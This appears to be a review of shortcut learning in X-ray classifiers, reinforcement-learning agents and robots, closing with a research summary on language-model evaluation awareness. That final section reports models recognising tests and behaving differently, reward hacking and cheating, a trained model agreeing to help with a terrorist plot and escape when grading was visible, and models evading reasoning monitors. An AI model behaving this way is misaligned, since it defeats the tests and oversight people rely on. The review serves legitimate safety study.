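| 50% | 84% | 51% | 18% |
| 75% | 91% | 45% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 11% | 86% |
| 100%, degraded images | 84% | 6% | 77% |

These figures are averages over seven image representations. The researchers kept each representation fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it. A developer who tested only on matching images would choose the classifier trained with a perfectly reliable texture, but that classifier does far worse on conflicting images than one trained with an uninformative texture. Degrading the training images did not help, because the texture still predicted the category.

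To test the effect of early experience, Park and colleagues also trained whole networks in two stages. Before the second stage, networks that had seen uninformative textures classified 30.5% of conflicting images correctly, compared with 8.8% for those whose textures had matched 75% of the time. In the second stage, every network trained on images in which the texture was a strong shortcut. Accuracy in the first group fell to 4.7% after one pass, and it was zero in both groups after 48 passes, so early experience delayed reliance on the shortcut but did not prevent it. These results give developers more reason to control a cue's reliability throughout training than to focus on an early period. The textures were artificial, so the exact numbers are of little use for predicting results on X-rays.

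### When a shortcut causes failure

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out when a classifier will use a shortcut and when this will harm it. The model has three quantities, each of which is +1 or −1:

- Y is the correct label, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Both values are equally common.
- Z is an invariant feature, which is equally reliable in every environment.
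- S is a shortcut, whose reliability varies between environments.

The number γ measures how well Z agrees with the label, and ρ does the same for S:

P(Z = Y) = (1 + γ) ÷ 2 and P(S = Y) = (1 + ρ) ÷ 2

A value of 1 means the feature is always right, 0 means it is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is wrong more often than right. ρₕ is the value in the home environment and ρₙ is the value in the new one. The errors of Z and S are independent given the label.

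The classifier adds Z and S with a weight for each and answers with the sign of the total. If the features agree, it gives their shared answer. If they disagree, it follows the one with the greater weight. It therefore always gives the same answer as S once S has the greater weight, even if Z still has some weight. Li proves that standard training with a penalty on large weights reaches this point when

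ρₕ > γ

In other words, the classifier uses the shortcut when it is more reliable than the invariant feature in training. Whether this does any harm depends on a separate condition. In the new environment, the shortcut's error rate exceeds that of the invariant feature by

(γ − ρₙ) ÷ 2

Therefore, if ρₙ < γ, the classifier does worse than one that uses only Z, and if ρₙ < 0, it does worse than chance.

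For example, with Li's values of 0.55 for γ and 0.80 for ρₕ, the invariant feature is right 77.5% of the time at the home hospital and the shortcut is right 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, when the two disagree, the odds are about 2.6 to 1 that the shortcut is right, so following the shortcut is the best policy at that hospital.

| Environment | ρ | Errors using the shortcut | Errors using the invariant feature |
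|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.80 | 10% | 22.5% |
| New, shortcut slightly weaker | 0.70 | 15% | 22.5% |
| New, shortcut much weaker | 0.20 | 40% | 22.5% |
| New, shortcut reversed | −0.30 | 65% | 22.5% |

The same classifier is better than its alternative in the second row and much worse in the last row. Its training data are identical in all these cases, so we can't tell from them which case will occur. More data from the same environment would not help. With 600 training examples, a learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer training errors already chooses the shortcut at least 99% of the time.

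If Z is perfectly reliable, the classifier in Li's model makes no errors in any environment, because it gives the shortcut some weight but less than Z. Alavi's classifier failed even though the true sign was perfectly reliable, because the shortcut was also perfectly reliable in training and was larger than the true sign. Both models are far simpler than a network that reads X-rays, and neither estimates how often real shortcuts meet these conditions.

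### Training methods against shortcuts

Developers can give some training examples more weight so that the shortcut stops predicting the label. In group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), they sort the images by diagnosis and shortcut into groups such as pneumonia with a token and pneumonia without one. Training then concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. If the token agrees with the diagnosis only half the time after weighting, ρₕ is effectively zero and the classifier has to use the invariant feature. Zech and colleagues achieved something similar by giving both hospitals the same pneumonia rate.

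Group DRO works only for shortcuts that someone has identified and labelled. Just Train Twice avoids the need for shortcut labels by training one network, finding the examples it gets wrong, and training a second network with extra copies of those examples. It assumes that most of the first network's mistakes are cases where the shortcut misled it, although some may be difficult or mislabelled.

Invariant risk minimisation uses differences between training environments. Suppose that the shortcut's ρ is 0.95 at one hospital and 0.65 at another. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both depends only on the average ρ, 0.80, and produces a classifier that relies on the shortcut, as before. But the shortcut is right 97.5% of the time at one hospital and 82.5% at the other, while the invariant feature is right 77.5% of the time at both. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features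 that allow one final classifier to be the best possible at every training hospital, which here means keeping the invariant feature, Z, and discarding the shortcut, S. If the training hospitals all had the same ρ, the method could not distinguish the two. Li cites several studies in which such methods learned shortcuts or failed when the data distribution shifted.

Developers can also vary the training images by adding data from more hospitals or by editing images in ways that should not change the diagnosis, such as removing tokens or altering contrast. In the 2025 review, a network that detects multiple sclerosis lesions scored 0.933 on outside data when trained with artificially generated images and 0.836 when trained without them. But *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) points out that more data do not necessarily help. Adding hospitals can even introduce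 new shortcuts if their disease rates differ.

Removing one shortcut can also increase errors on some images. Suppose a classifier adds up three features: the sign of disease contributes 3 points, a token 4 and the image's brightness 2. If only the token misleads, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the classifier is correct. If developers edit the images so that brightness no longer matters, the total falls to 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. Removing the token instead would keep the classifier correct even when brightness misleads, because the sign of disease contributes more points. Alavi proves that, in this kind of model, removing a shortcut never makes the worst-affected group less accurate, even when it harms other groups.

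The edits also have to preserve the diagnosis. If a program erases the signs of pneumonia along with the token but keeps the label, the classifier learns to ignore those signs. In one of Alavi's simulations, one bad edit among 1,000 otherwise perfect examples reduced accuracy in the worst-affected group to zero. Regularisation, which discourages a classifier from fitting every example exactly, made the classifier less sensitive to such mistakes.

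More detailed labels can also help. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that networks trained on chest X-rays with finer annotations based their decisions on more appropriate regions than networks trained with a single label per image, and did better on outside data.

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, while a generative classifier learns how probable the image is under each label and then applies Bayes' rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak do this with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They add noise to an image, have the model remove it once for each label, assuming that label is correct, and choose the label that gives the smallest error. The model has to account for the whole image, so it has to keep learning after it has found a token.

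Li and colleagues compared this method with others on five standard tests. They trained every classifier from scratch and chose settings by performance on data from the original environment, without knowledge of the shift. The table shows accuracy in the new environment or, where a test compares groups, in the worst-affected group.

| Method | Birds on unusual backgrounds | Hair colour in portraits | Tissue slides from a new hospital | Satellite images from later years | Online comments |
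|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 32% | 51% | 78% | 28% | 53% |
| Learning from Failure | 29% | 34% | 66% | 31% | 49% |
| Just Train Twice | 33% | 42% | 66% | 32% | 56% |
| Equal weight for each label | 32% | 69% | 78% | 26% | 58% |
| Generative classifier | 79% | 69% | 91% | 36% | 61% |

Learning from Failure, like Just Train Twice, uses one network's mistakes to decide what a second should concentrate on. On slides from a new hospital, the test closest to the X-ray problem, both did worse than ordinary training. The generative classifier did best on all five tests, though only narrowly on hair colour. On home data, it was more accurate in three of the tests, but accuracy on online comments fell from 91% to 80%. In the image tests, the classifiers also differed in network design, and Li and colleagues describe the slide results as noisy, so the advantage may not come entirely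 from the generative method.

Even a perfect generative classifier would use some shortcuts. In the minimal model, it would correctly learn how reliable both features are, apply Bayes' rule and use the shortcut whenever ρₕ is greater than γ. It can help when ordinary training would stop before learning a reliable feature, but not when the shortcut is the better cue at the home hospital.

Methods that target known shortcuts do not always work either. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline birds in photographs and classify them as land or water birds. When the background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, an ordinary network assigned the wrong type to 12.6% of the birds' pixels in a balanced test. Group DRO and a method that alters backgrounds each reduced this to 11.7%. Training the ordinary network on balanced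 data reduced it to 5.7%. With a second network design, altering backgrounds made no difference and Group DRO slightly increased the error.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, cite growing evidence that gains from such methods do not necessarily persist under real shifts. Alavi's results also depend on knowing the shortcut. When the procedure could choose from the exact edits that undo each test's shortcuts, on two tests it beat methods that use group labels. When a program generated the edits, the procedure still beat ordinary training on five of six tests, but by less than it did with exact edits.

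### What a hospital can check

A hospital that buys a classifier usually cannot retrain it but can test it on its own patients. Chapagai and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds on a local sample before using the system. This would have revealed the missed oedema at Stanford. The sample needs enough sick patients to estimate sensitivity precisely. If a classifier detects 40 of 50 cases, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. A random sample would need about 5,000 X-rays to include 50 cases of a disease as rare as pneumonia was in the Indiana data.

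The hospital should also calculate how many false alarms to expect. Zech and colleagues set a threshold for their combined network so that it caught at least 95% of the Indiana pneumonia cases. It found 38 of the 39, but it also flagged about 2,900 of the 3,768 patients without pneumonia, so only 1.3% of its alarms were correct. An AUC of 0.815 does not show this, partly because AUC does not depend on how common the disease is.

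Good results on local patients do not prove that a classifier avoids shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing on outside data is not sufficient. The minimal model shows why: a shortcut with ρₙ of 0.70 still does better than the invariant feature. Some shortcuts exist at nearly every hospital. Zech and colleagues mention that NIH images of pneumothorax, in which air in the chest makes a lung collapse, often show the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that detects tubes could do well on routine images anywhere but miss pneumothorax in new emergency patients, who need the diagnosis most. A hospital can check for this shortcut by testing separately on patients without tubes. Testing each scanner and department separately also prevents differences in disease rates from inflating the overall score.

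Many systems display a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the score, so that a doctor can check whether the network relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues found that these maps are a poor safeguard. On X-rays from Stanford, the hottest point of the older network's map fell inside the area radiologists had marked 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by other radiologists. False alarms usually had maps as anatomically plausible as those of correct alarms. Adding a measure of the map's plausibility to an error detector based on the network's confidence never improved the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, and lowered it for the older network in Hanoi.

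Confidence was more useful. In Hanoi, 57% of the older network's alarms were false, compared with 42% of the half it was most confident about. A hospital could use confidence to decide which alarms a radiologist should check first, but it would still miss errors the network made with high confidence.

A classifier can also become less accurate without moving to another hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of patients from the same institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the set ending in February 2021 and 0.67 on the set ending in January 2022. A hospital can track a classifier's alarm rate and average confidence every week without any new diagnoses, and investigate when a scanner or the mix of patients changes. But a steady alarm rate can hide a growing number of missed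 cases if false alarms increase at the same time. To detect that, radiologists have to keep reading a random sample of images themselves, including some the classifier did not flag.

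## Game-playing agents and robots that follow the wrong cue

A chest X-ray classifier produces a score for someone else to act on, but systems that play games or control robots act on their own inferences. A misleading cue can therefore send them to the wrong place, and they may take an efficient route there. Many of these systems are trained by reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes a reward, a rule that gives points for certain outcomes. Training then adjusts a neural network until its actions earn as many points as possible. Researchers call the resulting way of choosing actions a policy.

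### Skill without the intended goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to show goal misgeneralisation. In this failure, a trained agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something that matched the intended goal only during training.

An agent can also lose its competence. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that no longer plays properly when the contrast of the images it receives is changed.

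In other cases the reward itself is wrong. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* describes a boat-racing game in which an agent could score points by hitting targets without finishing the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average. An agent with a misgeneralised goal, by contrast, scores badly in the new environment even when the reward expresses exactly what the designer wanted.

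### The moved coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle or a monster ends the attempt, and only the coin earns a reward.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged monsters and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, the end of the level had been a perfect cue to the reward's location. After the change, the end looked the same but no longer indicated where the reward was, which is a cue-cause shift.

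Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The coin often lies on the way to the end, so an agent can pick it up without aiming for it. The trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters. In one level, the trained agent reached the end wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind it.

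In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues tested this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent's average reward hardly changed, so seeing the coin had almost no effect on where the agent went. In the original experiment, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than Langosco and colleagues calculated for an agent that ignored it completely, so the coin may have weakly attracted those agents.

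The failure became much rarer when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, and rarer still as they increased that share. Based on Armstrong's rates, an agent that ignored the coin at 2% would have lost less than 1% of its training reward, because it would still have collected the coin in the other 98% of levels and in more than half of the altered ones. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the last 20% of each level during training, and their agent then collected it anywhere in the level.

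A little variety in training does not always stop an agent from learning the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and the agents kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

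### A partner that leads the wrong way

A CoinRun agent sees only the game, so it gets no signal when it misses a reward. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that did get such a signal and still failed. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode, gaining points for each correct sphere and losing points for each wrong one. In training, a partner controlled by a program sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

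The researchers then substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it skilfully around obstacles and kept losing points, scoring far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it could in principle have detected the losses and searched for the right order itself. But following the partner had worked in training, so training probably did little to teach the agent what repeated losses meant.

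When the researchers turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. An agent that does nothing scores about zero, whereas the misled agent used its skill to collect penalties. This difference is the main reason researchers distinguish goal misgeneralisation from loss of competence. Shah and colleagues did not design this example to fail, but they did design many of their others to, and they acknowledge that such examples are little evidence of how common the problem is.

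### Whether the agent has a goal

One could object that "goal" is a word observers apply to the agent. Langosco's CoinRun network chooses buttons from the current image, with no memory of earlier ones, and nobody wrote a goal into it. On this view, the agent has only a policy, whose movements are useful in training but not elsewhere.

Shah and colleagues accept much of this, since their definition does not require the network to represent a goal or want anything. It requires that the agent's behaviour in the new environment fit some goal other than the intended one, and that the agent be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would make it perform well. They even apply the definition to the pneumonia network, which they say has the goal of detecting the hospital. Used this broadly, "misgeneralised goal" means little more than "shortcut".

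Langosco and colleagues use a stricter definition, which compares how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some target with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule. They tested this on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. But the fixed rules could consider only the kind of square directly ahead. A rule that used the whole image, as the CoinRun network does, would be a much stronger alternative explanation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also requires low reward without saying how low.

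The two descriptions lead to different predictions. An agent with a goal should find new routes to it when the old ones are blocked, ignore things that merely resemble it, and choose consistently between options it has never seen together. An agent with only a set of trained responses should repeat them whether or not they achieve anything.

CoinRun is a poor place to compare these predictions, because moving right and heading for the end of the level usually look the same. Mazes are better, because a habit of moving up and right would often lead to a dead end. Langosco's mouse faced a new maze each time and still reached the corner, which favours the goal description.

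Two other results from the same study favour trained responses. In one game, agents earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. After training with few keys and many chests, they went out of their way to collect keys they did not need. This fits a goal of owning keys, but the game also displays pictures of the keys an agent already has in a corner of the screen, and the agents occasionally spent the rest of a game trying to reach those pictures.

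The other result comes from an altered CoinRun with an end wall that the agent could pass through. Langosco's network has two outputs, one that chooses actions and one that estimates future reward. The estimate was highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. The agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there. If both outputs served one stored goal, the agent should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Training had evidently given the two outputs different targets, neither of which was the coin.

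Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents choose consistently. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some agents had the same target throughout training, while others were trained on one target and then another. They then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, 100 times per pair. If an agent has stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

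Training did not require this consistency, so it is good evidence that describing these agents by their preferences is useful. It is weaker evidence that the network contains anything like a goal, because an agent that simply moved more readily towards crosses than rings, and towards red than black, would also choose consistently.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating them. Better predictions would normally make such an agent more reliable in new environments, but if its ratings are wrong, better predictions help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

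### Robots that ignore the instruction

Robots can have the same problem. Many now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it to imitate demonstrations. In many tests, a robot could succeed without using its instructions, so doing well doesn't show that it follows them.

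In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. The scenes closely resembled those in training, and the robot's task was mostly clear from each one. In such cases, learning to use the instruction does little to lower the training loss. *APT* (2026) proves that ignoring the instruction raises the loss by at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the model has seen the scene.

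Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, define this kind of shortcut formally. T is the task that the instruction specifies, U is the visual information needed to carry it out, Z is an irrelevant visual cue, and A is the action. In training, T and Z are statistically dependent, so the cue carries information about the task. The intended policy chooses actions from U and T, while a shortcut policy chooses them from U and Z:

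intended: π(A | U, T)  shortcut: π(A | U, Z)

The two policies behave alike as long as each task appears with its usual cue. To tell them apart, the researchers tested each task with the other task's cue. In one simulation, a robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right. The background was brown in every demonstration of the left-hand task and white in every demonstration of the right-hand one. In the test, the robot was told to do the left-hand task in front of a white background or the right-hand task in front of a brown one.

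The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. No trial counts as both a success and a shortcut, and the remaining trials include those in which the robot attempted the right task but failed. The table compares ordinary training with the researchers' remedy, task scrubbing. SmolVLA is a small model, π₀ and π₀.₅ are larger ones, and SmolVLA-V1 is SmolVLA with a different underlying vision-language model.

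| Cue and model | Training | Crossed: succeeded | Crossed: followed the cue | Crossed: neither | Usual pairs: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera angle, SmolVLA | Ordinary | 10% | 0% | 90% | 62% |
| | Scrubbed | 73% | 0% | 27% | 74% |
| Camera angle, π₀ | Ordinary | 0% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| | Scrubbed | 48% | 0% | 52% | 69% |
| Camera angle, π₀.₅ | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| | Scrubbed | 28% | 28% | 44% | 45% |
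| Background, π₀ | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| | Scrubbed | 62% | 0% | 38% | 85% |
| Cup colour and towel, SmolVLA-V1 (real robot) | Ordinary | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| | Scrubbed | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |

With ordinary training, SmolVLA and π₀ both do badly when a camera angle is paired with a different instruction from the one it accompanied in training, but they fail in different ways. SmolVLA usually fails to complete the instructed task but does not go for the wrong object, which looks like a loss of competence. π₀ nearly always reaches for the object that matches the camera angle, which looks like goal misgeneralisation. Their success rates of 10% and 0% do not show this difference. The shortcut rate in the camera-angle test depends only on which of two bowls the gripper is nearer to when it first closes. It therefore does not measure skill, and a robot that reaches for the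 wrong bowl may still fail to carry out the wrong task.

The models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine whether a robot uses the shortcut. In the camera-angle test, replacing only the vision-language model inside SmolVLA raised its shortcut rate from 0% to 45%. General ability did not predict resistance to the shortcut, since a variant built on the vision-language model with the best average benchmark results also had a high shortcut rate.

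To find out how the cue takes effect, Gerigk and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the image or the instruction to the part that produces movements, one layer of the network at a time. In the early layers, the image pulled the planned action towards the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled it back in later layers, but in models that used the shortcut, this correction was weak or in the wrong direction.

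Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that learns to identify the task from the network's visual features, while training adjusts those features to make the task harder to identify. The features that reveal the task therefore keep changing, and the instruction becomes the more stable signal. The information remains, since a new classifier trained afterwards can still identify the task from the image. Gerigk and colleagues also tried penalising attention to the image. This raised their measure of the instruction's influence above 90% in every model, but π₀ still followed the cue in 68% of crossed trials.

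The remedy worked in two simulators and on a physical robot, but less reliably for some models. One of the three trained copies of π₀.₅ kept a shortcut rate of about 90% in the camera-angle test, and the three copies' average success on the usual pairs fell from 66% to 45%. Each experiment involved only two tasks, and each result on the physical robot comes from a single trained copy. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength of the remedy for each model and simulator partly by its success on crossed trials. A developer who does not know which cue is misleading cannot set up those trials, and the researchers do not yet have a reliable way to choose the strength without them.

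Robots can also fail by relying on the instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robots that respond to an instruction by repeating a movement or returning to a location from the demonstrations, despite what the camera shows. Such a robot may reach for where an object used to be, much as the CoinRun agent ran to where the coin had been. Giving the instruction more influence overall may not prevent this, because it can strengthen the habit as well as the robot's use of the instruction to find the object in the image.

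### What leads to the intended goal

More varied training helps if it includes situations in which the intended goal and its substitute require different actions. Such situations may arise only after the agent has been successful for a while. In another game tested by Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around them. In longer games they destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they gathered fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps also practiced after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples as intended.

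Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, analyse what happens when these situations are rare. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1 point and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.999 points. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average may therefore produce either that mouse or one that looks for the cheese. They prove that this can happen whenever the share of levels that distinguish the two behaviours is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average.

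Their alternative uses regret, which for a given level is

regret = best achievable reward − reward the agent gets

A second program searches for the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. The mouse that always goes to the corner has the highest regret, up to 1, in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so these mazes become common in training until the mouse looks for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its reward on any mixture of the available levels is within the same margin of the best.

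The proof assumes that designers can generate levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Current methods only approximate the ideal. In simple grid worlds, they produced goal misgeneralisation less often than ordinary training but did not eliminate it. The result about ordinary training also covers only what can happen, and CoinRun agents did learn to collect the coin even when ignoring it would have reduced their reward by less than 1%.

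When the training data fit several goals, another option is to ask a person which one is right. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with the coin moved, without any reward, and used their company's proprietary method to construct two candidate rewards, one favouring the coin and the other the end of the level. After a person picked the right one, the agent trained on it and collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels. An agent that pursued both candidates at once, without human help, collected it in 65.42%. Both did better than the original agent's 59.13%, but the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge overstates the result, since the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the new levels.

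Without such information, the outcome depends on which features the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It picked the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour matters more than shape. Brown and Young, however, found that shape usually had more influence than colour, and that crosses had more influence than any other shape. Developers therefore cannot safely rely on a general rule about colour and shape, and may have to test the particular network and objects they use.

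The order of training matters too. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents trained on one object and then another kept some preference for the first object's features, even when the second object lacked them. If the objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's other feature. Reversing the order could then change an agent's final preferences considerably, so we cannot predict what an agent will pursue from the last stage of training alone.

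## Language-model agents in tests and in real use

Language-model agents can pick up on how researchers arrange tests, just as a robot that follows the background instead of its instruction has picked up on how researchers arranged its demonstrations. These agents can run commands, search the web and edit files, sometimes over hundreds of steps. Developers train them partly on constructed tasks that a program grades, and test them on other constructed tasks before release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some cues that can indicate that an agent is in a constructed setting such as a test, including inconsistent responses from its tools, synthetic data, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour.

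A model shows evaluation awareness when it concludes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. An agent that mistakes real use for a test may treat real damage as harmless, or do what it expects a grader to reward. The opposite error, mistaking a test for real use, makes the test more informative because the agent behaves as it would in real use.

Training on graded tasks can make a model's behaviour depend on signs that it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The trained model cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It did both when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made a grader clearly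 visible.

### How researchers measure it

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so the simplest method is to count how often that reasoning mentions a test. This misses anything the model doesn't write down, and the wording can be hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that OpenAI's model o3 came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it. They count all reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario, whether or not the model says it is in a test, and call this metagaming.

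Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Needham and colleagues did this with nine models and 1,000 transcripts, half of them from tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, compared with 0.996 for people. Sometimes the question itself alerted the models to the possibility of a test. Direct questions show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not whether it would have done so unprompted during the task.

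A third method is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish tests from real use based on a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all the models it studied distinguish the two at some layers. But a probe can find information that the model does not act on. Similarly, a new classifier could still identify the task from the internal state of robots that had stopped following the misleading cue.

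In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared direct questions with two measures of stated reasoning, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model answered the direct question. Scheming tests are designed to detect hidden disobedience, and reward-hacking tests are designed to detect cheating.

| Source of the transcript | Judged a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
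|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

An alignment test checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, so nobody would expect a model to mention one while solving a mathematics problem. But the other columns also differ widely, and a report of "evaluation awareness" means little without the measure used.

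The figures also show how an agent could come to mistake real conversations for tests too often. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all tests correctly, but it also judged about one real conversation in 19 to be a test. If half of all transcripts come from tests, as in Needham's collection, a judgement of "test" is right about 95% of the time. If only one conversation in 1,000 is a test, it is right less than 2% of the time. An agent trained mostly on graded tasks faces this kind of drop in the proportion of tests when it enters real use. The models in Needham's study did guess "test" too often, although the study does not show that training was the reason.

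### How common it has become

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported a rise in evaluation awareness during an experimental training run. The share of alignment-test samples in which the model's reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say this happened during a part of o3's training that rewarded the model for solving hard tasks, before any safety training. The run included no alignment tasks, and the share stayed at zero on capability tests.

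Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because in one test the model reasoned more about grading but its reasoning did not get longer. Incentives seem to matter more. Awareness increased during training when researchers told the model that a high score would block its release, but not when they told it that a low score would.

More recent results are mixed. Forkast reports that Apollo found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But OpenAI's system card (the safety report published with a model), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The card also reports that the newer model is better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, so a fall in stated awareness would be weak evidence that awareness itself had fallen.

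Anthropic instead uses an automated investigator to examine the internal activations behind each test transcript. A judge then scores how strongly those activations link the model's belief that it is being tested to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 passed the threshold, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This figure is not comparable with Apollo's for GPT-5.5, which is based on what the model wrote. Cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether the belief made Mythos behave better or worse.

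Neo Research, an independent tester, found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are in a test (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

### Does the belief change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test might have acted the same way without recognising it. To find out, researchers have to change whether the model takes the situation for a test while keeping the task the same.

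In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested how six OpenAI models respond to a warning during a long task, and compared the results with similar moments in anonymised records of real use of Codex, the company's programming agent. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, so these models quite often took real work for a test. The rate in real cases was far higher than in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, perhaps because the researchers selected moments when a warning had appeared.

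Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The same pattern appeared when models guessed the purpose themselves. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when a model guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material. An agent that suspects a warning is one of these planted instructions has a reason to ignore it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but this does not affect the experiment with instructions, which compared test cases only with each other.

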